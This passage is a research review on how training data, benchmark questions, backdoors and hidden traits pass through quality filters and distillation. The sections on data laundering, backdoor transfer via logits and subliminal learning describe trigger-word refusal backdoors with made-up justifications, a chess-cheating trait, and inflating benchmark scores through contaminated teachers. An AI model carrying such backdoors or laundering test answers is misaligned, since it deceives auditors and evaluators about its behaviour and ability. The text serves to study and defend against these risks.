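The factor of 20 is not comparable to the increase from 1% to 24%, because the factor describes how often leaked items occur among the selected documents, while the percentages count how many different questions occur at least once. Filtering a fixed pool cannot raise those percentages, because it only removes documents. So OLMo-2's developers must have started from a pool with more of these questions, perhaps because it was larger or included other websites. The classifier may then have kept questions that another filter would have discarded.

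One source was an educational website that had copied much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. Some of the other matches were false alarms, because a phrase like "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places. Measuring the classifier's own effect would require applying both filters to the same pool and counting the questions left in each selection.

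It is also unclear how much these leaks raised scores. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But EuroLLM-9B and Llama-2-7B, from other developers, had gaps of 6.4 and 3.9 points. Those models may have trained on the same leaked pages, or the matched questions may be easier.

### Other evidence

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports more reassuring results from searching samples of training data for 13-word runs that also occur in 12 benchmarks. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. The other three, including MMLU, had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, which fits the idea that educational filters increase overlap. But the matches came from shared reference passages and did not include leaked answers. Training on a passage that a test item draws on gives a model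 some advantage, but much less than training on the answer.

By contrast, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models, after answering a test question, wrote out other test items that were not in their input. On this basis it counts 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, as leaked. It then recalculates each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong, which is harsh because a model might have solved some of them without the leak. The leaks are strong evidence that test items entered training, but they don't show whether a quality filter let them in.

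Neither study repeats the haystack experiment or compares one pool before and after filtering. infini-gram-mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* tracks contamination in both DCLM's filtered dataset and raw web crawls, but the raw crawls it lists are from 2025, after DCLM's release. A difference in contamination between them could come from the date as easily as from the filter.

A filter can also use a benchmark without admitting any of its questions. Nait Saada and colleagues gave a classifier about 2,250 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, as its examples of good text. This set led to higher ARC-Easy scores than any other they tried. The number of questions matches the benchmark's official training set, so they probably didn't use test questions. If a developer did, a search for copied text would find nothing, even though the test had helped choose every document.

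### Removing test questions after filtering

Developers can search separately for test questions and remove any documents that contain them, which is called decontamination. For Beam, Reflection split each test item into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and removed a training document if it contained at least 30% of any item's runs. Because the percentage is measured against the test item, not the document, the search can find a short question inside a long page.

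A 60-token question has 48 overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and a document must contain at least 15 of them for the search to find it. Copying 27 consecutive tokens is enough. But if someone changes a word at least every 13 tokens, no run survives and the search finds nothing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies doesn't end contamination, because paraphrases, partial solutions, discussions and machine-written variants can still point to the answer.

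If a strong filter has raised the share of leaked items 20-fold, decontamination must find and remove 95% of them just to bring that share back to where it was. Godey and colleagues chose not to decontaminate their own training data because they were unsure that it was in their interest. They would be comparing their models with others whose developers might not have decontaminated their data.

Choosing another classifier may help more. Reflection found that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers agreed poorly with human judgments on a small set of deliberately tricky pages, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.52. Its own classifier reached 0.91 and made training 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's did, measured on general web text. So good training data doesn't seem to require the classifier that ranked test questions so high, although Reflection doesn't report how its own classifier ranks them.

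### Reusing an old filter after a deletion

What happens to leaked test questions could also happen to removed data. Suppose a developer trained its classifier with a forum's posts as the good set, and later has to remove the forum. It deletes the posts but keeps the classifier. The classifier is likely to give high scores to any copies of the posts on other websites, because it was trained to favor that kind of text. If the developer keeps only the top-scoring 5% of the pool, the copies could become up to 20 times as common in the new training data as in the pool.

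An old quality filter could therefore help bring back removed text, but only if copies are still in the pool. None of these studies tested this. Searching for copies of the removed posts would reduce the risk, but like decontamination, it can miss paraphrases.

Rebuilding the classifier without the forum takes fairly little compute because such classifiers are small. Applying it to the whole collection takes more. Godey and colleagues used about 2,800 GPU-hours to score 6.5 billion English documents, still a small fraction of the more than one million GPU-hours in their computing grants. But their classifier was trained on 500,000 documents labeled by Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model. If that model had been trained on the forum, its labels could depend on the forum even if none of the 500,000 documents came from there.

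## Does a student model inherit the data its teacher was trained on?

Training a small classifier on a large model's labels is a simple case of *distillation*, which means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. Developers mostly use distillation to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Some also recommend it for privacy, because the student never trains on the teacher's training data.

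### Two kinds of distillation

At each position in a text, a language model gives every vocabulary entry v a score z_v, called a *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

In *sequence distillation*, the teacher writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the student trains on that answer like any other text. It minimizes

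−Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where p_S is the student's probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

In *logit distillation*, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. It minimizes the KL divergence at each position, summed over the text:

Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time, "Sydney" 9% and "Melbourne" 1%. In sequence distillation, the student is trained on one of these words, probably "Canberra". In logit distillation, it is trained on all three percentages. With unlimited samples for each prompt, the two methods would teach the student the same probabilities. But developers usually save only one or a few answers per prompt, so the text rarely includes the teacher's unlikely answers.

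Logits can also carry far more information than sampled tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, one sampled token holds at most 15.6 bits, while 1,000 stored logits of 16 bits each hold up to 16,000 bits.

Running a large teacher takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to save its outputs and use them for several students. The saved file can remain after the teacher and its training data are deleted. For example, if a hospital deletes its patient records and the model trained on them, the model's saved answers to unrelated questions may still be on a server. Searching that file would turn up no patient records, but a new student trained on it would still depend on the deleted records D, because the student is A(R; g(D)), where g(D) is the saved file.

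### Finding the teacher's data through the student

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how well distillation protects the privacy of a teacher's training data. They removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained the teacher on 30,000 of the rest, and used the other 14,725 to distill it into a student. They then adapted LiRA, a membership inference attack, by training shadow teachers with and without a target image, distilling each into a shadow student, and comparing those students with the real one.

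The attack was less accurate on average against students than against teachers, but some images gained almost no protection. For 5% of the teacher's images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. It fell by less than 5 points for the same share of a set of shopping records, and by less than 4 points for the same share of a set of hospital records.

A second attack used only the teacher's predictions on the student's images, and never queried a model about the target itself. For each target, it worked as follows:

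1. Train shadow teachers with and without the target image.
2. Find the ten student images whose predictions differ most between the two groups.
3. For each of these images, take the score the real teacher gives to the target's label, such as "bird".
4. Multiply the ten likelihood ratios together.

For a photograph of a red parrot, this attack was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The other eight had similar red colors, and training on the parrot had made the teacher more likely to confuse them with birds.

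The parrot was an unusually easy target. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found only about 0.1% of the teacher's training images. But the attack used the same predictions that a developer saves for distillation, so the saved file alone can reveal some of the teacher's data. Deleting the predictions for other birds would have left most of the evidence about the parrot.

There is a firm upper limit on such leaks. If the developer chose the prompts and the student's other data without using the teacher's data D, then

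I(D; student) ≤ I(D; saved outputs) ≤ I(D; teacher)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple: anyone who has the teacher can distill a student from it and run any test on that student. The best possible test on the teacher must therefore be at least as good as the best test on the student. For the same reason, a differential privacy guarantee for the teacher also covers the student.

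The limit doesn't apply to every test. Jagielski and colleagues detected members more easily from the student than from the saved predictions, even though the student can't contain more information about the teacher's data. Training the student seems to make some of that information easier to extract. The attack on saved predictions also got stronger when the researchers put the duplicates back, so that some of the student's images closely matched the teacher's.

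### How much text does a student recite?

Language models leak in a similar way. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, split 11,000 instructions and answers evenly between teacher and student. Across six distillation methods, the strongest attacks on the students had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83. The students also reproduced 11.35% of the samples that their teachers had memorized.

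That last figure probably overstates what the students inherited, because it counts every sample that both models complete correctly, including any that the student would have completed without the teacher. Extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied passage, where the answers may be easy to guess.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a better control and found much less inheritance in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. As the control, they trained a model of the student's size on the same passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, wrote the next 50 exactly.

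| Passages | Number | Also memorized by the student |
|---|---|---|
| All that the teacher memorized | 3,327 | 694 (21%) |
| Those that the model without a teacher did not memorize | 1,955 | 18 (0.9%) |

Almost everything that the teacher and student both memorized was easy enough for a small model to memorize without a teacher. This student had also trained on all the passages, so a student that hadn't would probably recite even fewer. Sequence distillation passed on 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorized passages as logit distillation did, perhaps because training on sampled text treats one exact wording as the only right answer.

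The two measures can differ because a student can carry a statistical trace of a record without being able to reproduce it. The trace alone matters to a patient whose presence in a dataset is sensitive, but the 0.9% figure is more relevant to a copyright owner worried about copying.

### Records that only the teacher receives

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. Some developers also put a reference answer in the teacher's prompt. For a question x, a reference answer r and the student's own text ŷ, the student minimizes

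KL( q(· | x, r, ŷ_<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<t) )

where q is the teacher's distribution. A hospital could use this method with confidential diagnoses as reference answers, and the student would receive only the case descriptions.

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can tell from the student which records the developer used. These records are the pairs (x, r) in the teacher's prompt, not the data that trained the teacher. An ordinary attack, which measures how well the student predicts the reference answer, did little better than chance on a mathematics model (AUC 0.516).

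The researchers' own attack has the student write eight new answers. It compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from eight reference models trained without the record. In the mathematics test, the student's probability exceeded that maximum for only about 7% of tokens, so the attack gives those tokens full weight and the others very little. Across 15 students trained for mathematics, medicine or programming, the mean AUC was 0.875, while the best earlier method for each student averaged 0.614. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 21% to 74% of members. A version that used only the student's text, without probabilities, still reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

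These results show that an observer can tell which records the developer used. They don't show that the reference answers leaked, because the student did train on the questions. Training with differential privacy (ε of about 8) reduced the attack to chance but removed most of the benefit of distillation. The improvement fell from 5 points to 1.7 on a mathematics test and from 4 points to almost nothing on medical questions.

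### Laundering test questions

A teacher's training data may also include test questions. In *Training on the Test Model*, Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) studied this in search engines, where a teacher ranks documents and a student learns to imitate the ranking. They added test searches and their relevance ratings to the teacher's data. These additions made up less than 0.1% of the examples.

When the student copied only the order of the teacher's results, its score on a set of medical searches rose from 0.604 to 0.718 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its score rose slightly on one of two general web-search tests and fell on the other. Part of the gain may not have come from leaked answers, because in a variant that also passed on the teacher's scores, adding the medical test to the teacher's data raised the student's score on one of the web-search tests more than adding that web-search test did.

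About a month later, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, gave a more dramatic demonstration with a general language benchmark. They trained a tiny two-layer model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, and used it as the teacher. The student trained on 20,000 medical exam questions from another source. Its loss was

L = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft

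where L_hard compares the student's answers with the correct ones and L_soft compares its scores with the teacher's. Without the teacher, the student scored 25.8% on GPQA, about the same as guessing. With it, the student averaged 73.9% over three runs, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models.

The effect survived large changes to the setup. These results are from single runs.

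| Setup | Student's GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only (α = 0) | 25.8% |
| Teacher's scores with 10% of the weight (α = 0.1) | 48.5% |
| Teacher's scores only (α = 1) | 74.7% |
| The same, after five students in a row, each teaching the next | 72.2% |
| The same, with 500 medical questions instead of 20,000 | 49.0% |
| Medical answer options replaced with random characters | 56.6% |
| All medical answer options made identical | 50.0% |

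A two-layer model can't solve graduate-level science problems, so nearly all of the gain must come from the leaked test. The chain of five students is especially worrying for anyone tracing contamination, because the last student's developer could inspect the training data of both that student and its immediate teacher and find no GPQA questions.

The results for more capable models are harder to interpret. Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached only about 36% and 39%, and the main comparison doesn't show how those models score without the contaminated teacher. Mansurov and colleagues recommend using teachers whose training data is known and keeping benchmark answers private. Private answers prevent deliberate laundering but make it harder for outsiders to find errors in the test.

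### What passes through sampled text?

*Data Laundering* used logit distillation, but many developers can get only text from a commercial teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared logit distillation with distillation from text. It tested each method on 3,000 answers to general questions from the Dolly dataset and on 3,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had continued. None of these four channels contained any test questions.

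They tested three properties of the teacher:

- *GPQA*: the teacher trained on the main GPQA set of 448 questions, which includes all 198 Diamond questions used to test the students.
- *ARC-Challenge*: the teacher trained on the 1,119 official training questions of this school science benchmark, and the students took the separate test.
- *Backdoor*: the teacher learned to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words.

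The table shows each student's original score and how many percentage points it changed after distillation. For the backdoor, the score is the share of triggered requests that the student refused.

| Property | Student | Original score | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen 1.7B | 24.2 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| GPQA | Qwen 0.6B | 26.3 | +3.5 | +3.0 | +5.1 | +3.5 |
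| GPQA | Gemma 4B | 29.3 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| GPQA | Gemma 2B | 25.3 | +4.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| ARC | Qwen 1.7B | 73.7 | +3.1 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| ARC | Qwen 0.6B | 50.0 | +6.3 | +5.5 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| ARC | Gemma 4B | 89.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| ARC | Gemma 2B | 77.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Backdoor | Qwen 1.7B | 0.0 | +0.5 | +9.0 | +3.0 | +69.0 |
| Backdoor | Qwen 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +19.0 |
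| Backdoor | Gemma 4B | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +84.0 |
| Backdoor | Gemma 2B | 1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +55.0 |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four channels. The GPQA figures are weak evidence for this. With 198 questions and a score of about 26%, one standard error is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 198) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

so a typical gain from the number lists is about one standard error, or six questions. Fifteen of the 16 changes are positive, which looks more convincing. But the four results for each student all start from the same original score, so one unlucky original run would make all four look like gains. Qwen 1.7B started at 24.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Most results, including these benchmark scores, come from a single training run.

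The most useful check is a clean teacher, one that hadn't trained on the benchmark. They ran this control only for Qwen 0.6B.

| GPQA channel | Gain with clean teacher | Gain with contaminated teacher | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | +2.0 | +3.5 | 3 |
| Numbers, logits | +2.0 | +3.0 | 2 |
| Dolly, text | 0.0 | +5.1 | 10 |
| Dolly, logits | −0.5 | +3.5 | 8 |

More than half of the gain from number lists also appeared with a clean teacher. The Dolly results are more suggestive, but even a difference of ten questions is only about 1.6 standard errors.

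The ARC results for Qwen are much stronger statistically. The test has 1,172 questions, so one standard error is about 1.5 points, and Qwen 0.6B scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher with the ARC-trained teacher than with the clean one. But that teacher never trained on the test questions, so none of what it passed on is contamination. It passed on task knowledge, which might include science facts or just a better way of choosing among lettered options.

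Gemma shows hardly any gain on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve, which is plausible for the larger model at 89% but not for the smaller one at 78%. A simpler explanation is that the teacher had no gain to pass on, since its own score fell slightly after training on ARC, from 89.4% to 88.6%.

A better test of leakage would train one teacher on all 448 GPQA questions and another on only the 250 outside Diamond. Both would learn the task, but only the first would learn the test answers. Until someone runs this comparison, *Data Laundering* remains the better evidence that test answers can pass to a student, and the number-list results are weak evidence about whether those answers can pass through unrelated text. Other traits can pass through unrelated text, by mechanisms that depend partly on how closely the teacher and student are related.

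### Why a backdoor needs logits

The backdoor result is much clearer. Students trained on sampled text almost never refused triggered requests, while those trained on logits for Dolly answers refused 19% to 85.5% of them. These figures are for the most effective trigger, a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". Averaged over all four triggers tested, the refusal rate was 31% for Dolly logits and 1.3% for Dolly text.

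A likely reason is that a backdoored teacher behaves normally without its trigger. Suppose one of the trigger words in a question raises the teacher's probability of starting a refusal to one in a thousand. About three of 3,000 sampled answers would be refusals, but the logits would show the raised probability every time. The researchers stored the 1,000 highest logits for each token, enough to include many unlikely continuations.

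A search for the original refusal sentence would have missed the problem, because no student repeated it word for word. Some refusals gave a made-up reason. One response refused to write a database query on the grounds that the trigger "BadMagic" was not valid in that programming language. An auditor could easily mistake this for a sensible objection.

A backdoor can return if a developer removes the poisoned examples and retrains the teacher, but trains the next student on the old teacher's logits. Text sampled from the old teacher seems much safer against backdoors, but it is riskier than logits for memorized passages, so neither kind of saved output is safe for every purpose.

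### Unlearning a teacher after its outputs were saved

Unlearning changes the teacher's weights but not the outputs it has already produced. To remove a record's influence from the teacher, its outputs and the student, a developer has to update the teacher, regenerate its outputs and retrain the student from a point before it trained on the old ones.

In *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, Quan, Li and Montana (2025) try to reduce the computation needed to delete a training record's influence from a teacher and its student. They build on a method called SISA, which splits the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and averages their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part included it. Ordinary distillation removes this advantage because every part of the student learns from the combined teacher, so deleting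 one of the teacher's records means retraining the entire student.

Their method, PURGE, assigns each part of the teacher to only one part of the student. If several teacher parts share a student part, they join its training one after another, and the developer saves a checkpoint before each one joins. Deleting a record then takes four steps:

1. Retrain the teacher part that used the record.
2. Regenerate all saved labels that this part helped to produce.
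3. Return the affected student part to the checkpoint before that teacher part joined.
4. Continue training from there with the new labels.

With 32 teacher parts and 32 student parts, updating the student was about 32 times faster than retraining all of it. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.2%, practically the same as with ordinary SISA. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, accuracy was only 30.5% for the teacher and about 26% for the students.

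Quan and colleagues say there is little research on unlearning within distillation, and they tested only small image classifiers. A developer has to set up the partition before training, so PURGE can't repair an existing student. Splitting a large language model's training data into 32 parts would probably make the model much worse.

When unlearning is applied directly to the student, it is hard to verify that it worked. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, considers a student trained without permission on another model's solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, the student might refuse those problems or answer them with nonsense, and so pass a test of whether it can reproduce the solutions. It would still have the mathematical reasoning ability it gained from them.

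### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can help remove what a model has learned if the developer first applies unlearning to the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. A little more training on Korean text restored the ability. They also distilled the suppressed model into a new student with random starting weights. When trained on Korean text, this student learned the language far more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on it.

 

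The distillation text was the original unlabeled mixture, which included Korean documents. The student evidently learned little Korean from the suppressed teacher's predictions for those documents.

In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two students to match the outputs of a model that had never trained on Korean. One student started from the old bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the outputs almost perfectly, but only the first relearned Korean quickly. The hidden Korean ability had survived in the old weights without affecting the outputs, so the student that started from random weights didn't inherit it.

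This fits the laundering results. A contaminated teacher's training still affects its outputs, and a student can learn from that effect. Successful suppression removes most of the effect before distillation begins. Outputs saved before unlearning would still include it, so the developer has to generate new ones.

Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of compute. A cheaper variant, UNDO, only partly damages the suppressed model's weights before distilling:

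new weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

A larger α makes relearning harder but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. In a more realistic test on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, it also slowed relearning but lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score by 4.9 points on average.

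These experiments removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, and tested whether further training brought them back. Checking whether a single withdrawn record is gone needs a different test, because one record can affect a teacher's predictions about other things, as the parrot did. None of these studies ran membership inference on a student distilled from an unlearned teacher, so it is unknown whether unlearning before distillation also removes individual records.

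## Can teacher outputs pass on traits they never mention?

A teacher can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. A later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, the text is nothing but numbers:

1. Give a language model a standing instruction, such as that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
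2. Ask it to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student often names owls more than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen, training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favored cats raised the share of answers naming cats from 9.5% to 39%.

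Training on number lists can change a model's answers even if the teacher that wrote them has no special trait, so the experiment needs a second student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a test with a teacher altered to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on that teacher's lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training. The rate was at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers, so training on number lists alone can't explain the increase.

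### What the student picks up

The student may pick up a topic from the teacher without the teacher's opinion of it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's opinion did matter for the color crimson. Students named it as their favorite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it, but in only 3% when the teacher hated it.

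The trait can also shift to a similar one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability. In 75% of cases, an answer other than the teacher's trait gained the most. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An auditor who tests only for the original trait could miss the shift.

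Dubiński and colleagues also tested skills and backdoors, after filtering out any text related to them.

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Untrained model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Text of 11,000 answers to general instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Probabilities for 90,000 number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
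| Predicting an arbitrary function (R²) | Probabilities for 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The function came from a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, so no model could have known it beforehand. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and the best linear formula gives 0.27. The student therefore learned part of the function. Another student, trained on the teacher's sampled text, learned to answer with four numbers but had an R² of 0.00.

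The French backdoor did pass through sampled text, but only when the student trained on 4.5 million number lists from a different teacher. The student answered 17% of the trigger prompts in French at one point and 8.5% at the end of training. Sampled text may therefore protect against backdoors only in fairly small amounts.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose the teacher's weights change slightly, and the student then takes one small training step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any input. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) explains that this step either moves the student toward the teacher or is perpendicular to the teacher's change.

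The reason is short. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J describe how the outputs on the chosen input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is ax₁ + bx₂, and both teacher and student start with weights (0, 0). The input (2, 1) stands for a question about owls. Training on that question moves the teacher to (0.2, 0.1), so its owl score is 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The student never trains on the owl question. It takes one step, with learning rate η = 0.5, toward the teacher's output on one of these other inputs.

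| Input | Teacher's output | Student's new weights | Student's new owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

No input lowers the owl score. But with a different starting point, the same training example can push the student away from the trait. If the student starts at (0.4, −0.6), its owl score is 0.2, and its output for the input (1, 0) is 0.4. Training it to match the teacher's 0.2 lowers a to 0.3, and the owl score falls to 0.

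The theorem doesn't determine how much of a trait the student picks up. It also covers teachers whose weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher has the student's original weights plus an instruction. An experiment with networks that read handwritten digits matches the theorem more closely. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and it trains only on the ten. A student with the same starting weights learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognizes digits well above chance.

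Experiments in which the teacher and student have different base models mostly agree with the theorem. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another developer, on text from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a small effect when they trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The student went from never naming cats in 1,000 answers to naming them in a few percent of answers. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of answers.

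### Competing explanations

The theorem doesn't identify which numbers carry a love of owls, or what changes inside the student. Researchers have proposed several answers.

At most positions in a number list, teachers with different favorite animals would write the same next token. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues called the tokens at the few other positions *divergence tokens* and found that leaving them out of training removed most of the effect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this finding with a separate method that ranks tokens by their influence on the student. For most animals, the method picked mainly divergence tokens, and training on the influential tokens that were not divergence tokens did not produce the effect. The explanation worked less well for the OLMo model.

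Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models instead. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behavior in one direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average activity with the owl instruction − average activity with a neutral instruction

Removing the vector v from the teacher's activity while it wrote its lists prevented almost all of the trait from passing to the student. Adding v to a model without the instruction made its lists transmit the trait. Students also developed a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up the same preferences that v could produce directly. This account also fits the need for the teacher and student to share a base model, because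 a vector's effect on number lists differs between models.

A single vector doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce skills. Dubiński and colleagues optimized one directly on the random function, and it matched the student on ordinary inputs (R² of 0.39 for the vector and 0.38 for the student). On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. They tried vectors at only one layer at a time, so a more elaborate intervention might do better.

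Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account. They start from the observation that for an instruction s, a prompt p and a response r, a model's log-probabilities roughly follow

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

where ψ and φ turn text into vectors. Almost any example then has a slight positive or negative correlation with an instruction to love owls. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the student toward owls by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1. The average pushes add up to 500, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 100.

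To test this, they instructed a teacher model to answer in Spanish and scored each pair in an existing preference dataset by how much the instruction raised the teacher's preference for the better response over the worse one. They kept only the highest-scoring pairs, none of which contained Spanish. A student trained on these pairs answered in Spanish. Such effects also occurred when the teacher and student came from different model families. So a teacher can pass on a trait by selecting examples, without writing any.

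Other researchers look for an explanation in the model's output layer. A model scores each token in its vocabulary as z = w · h, where h is the model's internal state and w is the token's row of output weights. If two rows point in similar directions, raising one token's score tends to raise the other's. Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and that putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favor owls. But Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi's team still saw transfer after excluding such linked tokens.

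Madl has stronger evidence for a related case. He trained students on a teacher's outputs but excluded the name of a favored company or product from the training objective. The students' average probability for the excluded name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40, because they had learned to favor words whose output rows resembled the name's. Changing the name's row so it no longer overlapped with its neighbors removed nearly all the effect, while random changes of the same size did not. This mechanism doesn't require teacher and student to share starting weights.

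These explanations are partly compatible, because the divergence-token account covers where the signal is in the data and the steering-vector account covers what the student learns from it. Madl argues that traits pass by different routes in different set-ups, which would explain why no single account fits every experiment.

### Is the effect an artifact of the training method?

Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to them:

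W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the preference for cats was strongest at a middle value.

| Rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming cats | 11% | 19% | 39% | 30% | 12% | 11% | 1% | 1% |

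Subliminal learning vanished with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences when they used full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings.

Feng and colleagues challenged this in November 2026. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks needed a much higher one. Tuning the rate separately for each rank removed the middle peak, and the lowest ranks then showed the most transfer. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, although a preference for dogs required a million.

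Transfer depended on the number of different lists. In high-rank students, showing 25,800 lists twice produced more transfer than showing 10,000 lists 40 times. The log-linear account may explain this, since repetition multiplies the random pushes along with the useful ones, while new examples let the random ones cancel. Penalties on large weight changes, a common precaution against overfitting, strengthened transfer. At rank 128 with 10,000 lists, they raised the share of answers naming cats from 0% to about 80%.

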